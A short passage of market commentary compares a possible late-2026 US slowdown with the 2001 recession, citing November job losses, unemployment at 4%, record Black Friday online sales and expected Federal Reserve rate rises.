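Mackintosh considered the 2001 recession the big difference so far. The US economy shrank for part of that year as companies that had overspent on technology cut back. The recession hurt industries that had escaped the first losses, making their shares a less safe refuge than in 2000, and contributed to another deep selloff.

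The economic evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November after gaining 144,000 in October, Xinhua reported. Unemployment fell to 4%, the lowest since January 2025, but James Knightley, chief international economist at ING Bank, attributed the drop more to people leaving the workforce than to hiring. Consumers were still spending freely, with online sales on Black Friday up 11.1% to a record $13.1 billion, and a survey of Chicago-area businesses was stronger than economists had expected. One month of slight job losses, in figures the government will revise, is not enough to indicate a recession.

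Interest rates could make a downturn harder to stop than in 2001. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in January 2001, before the recession started. On 4 December 2026, traders put the chance of a rate rise the following week at about 95% and expected two more in 2027, because inflation was still too high. The Fed could cut rates instead if the economy weakened, but inflation would probably make it wait for clearer signs of trouble than it did in 2001.
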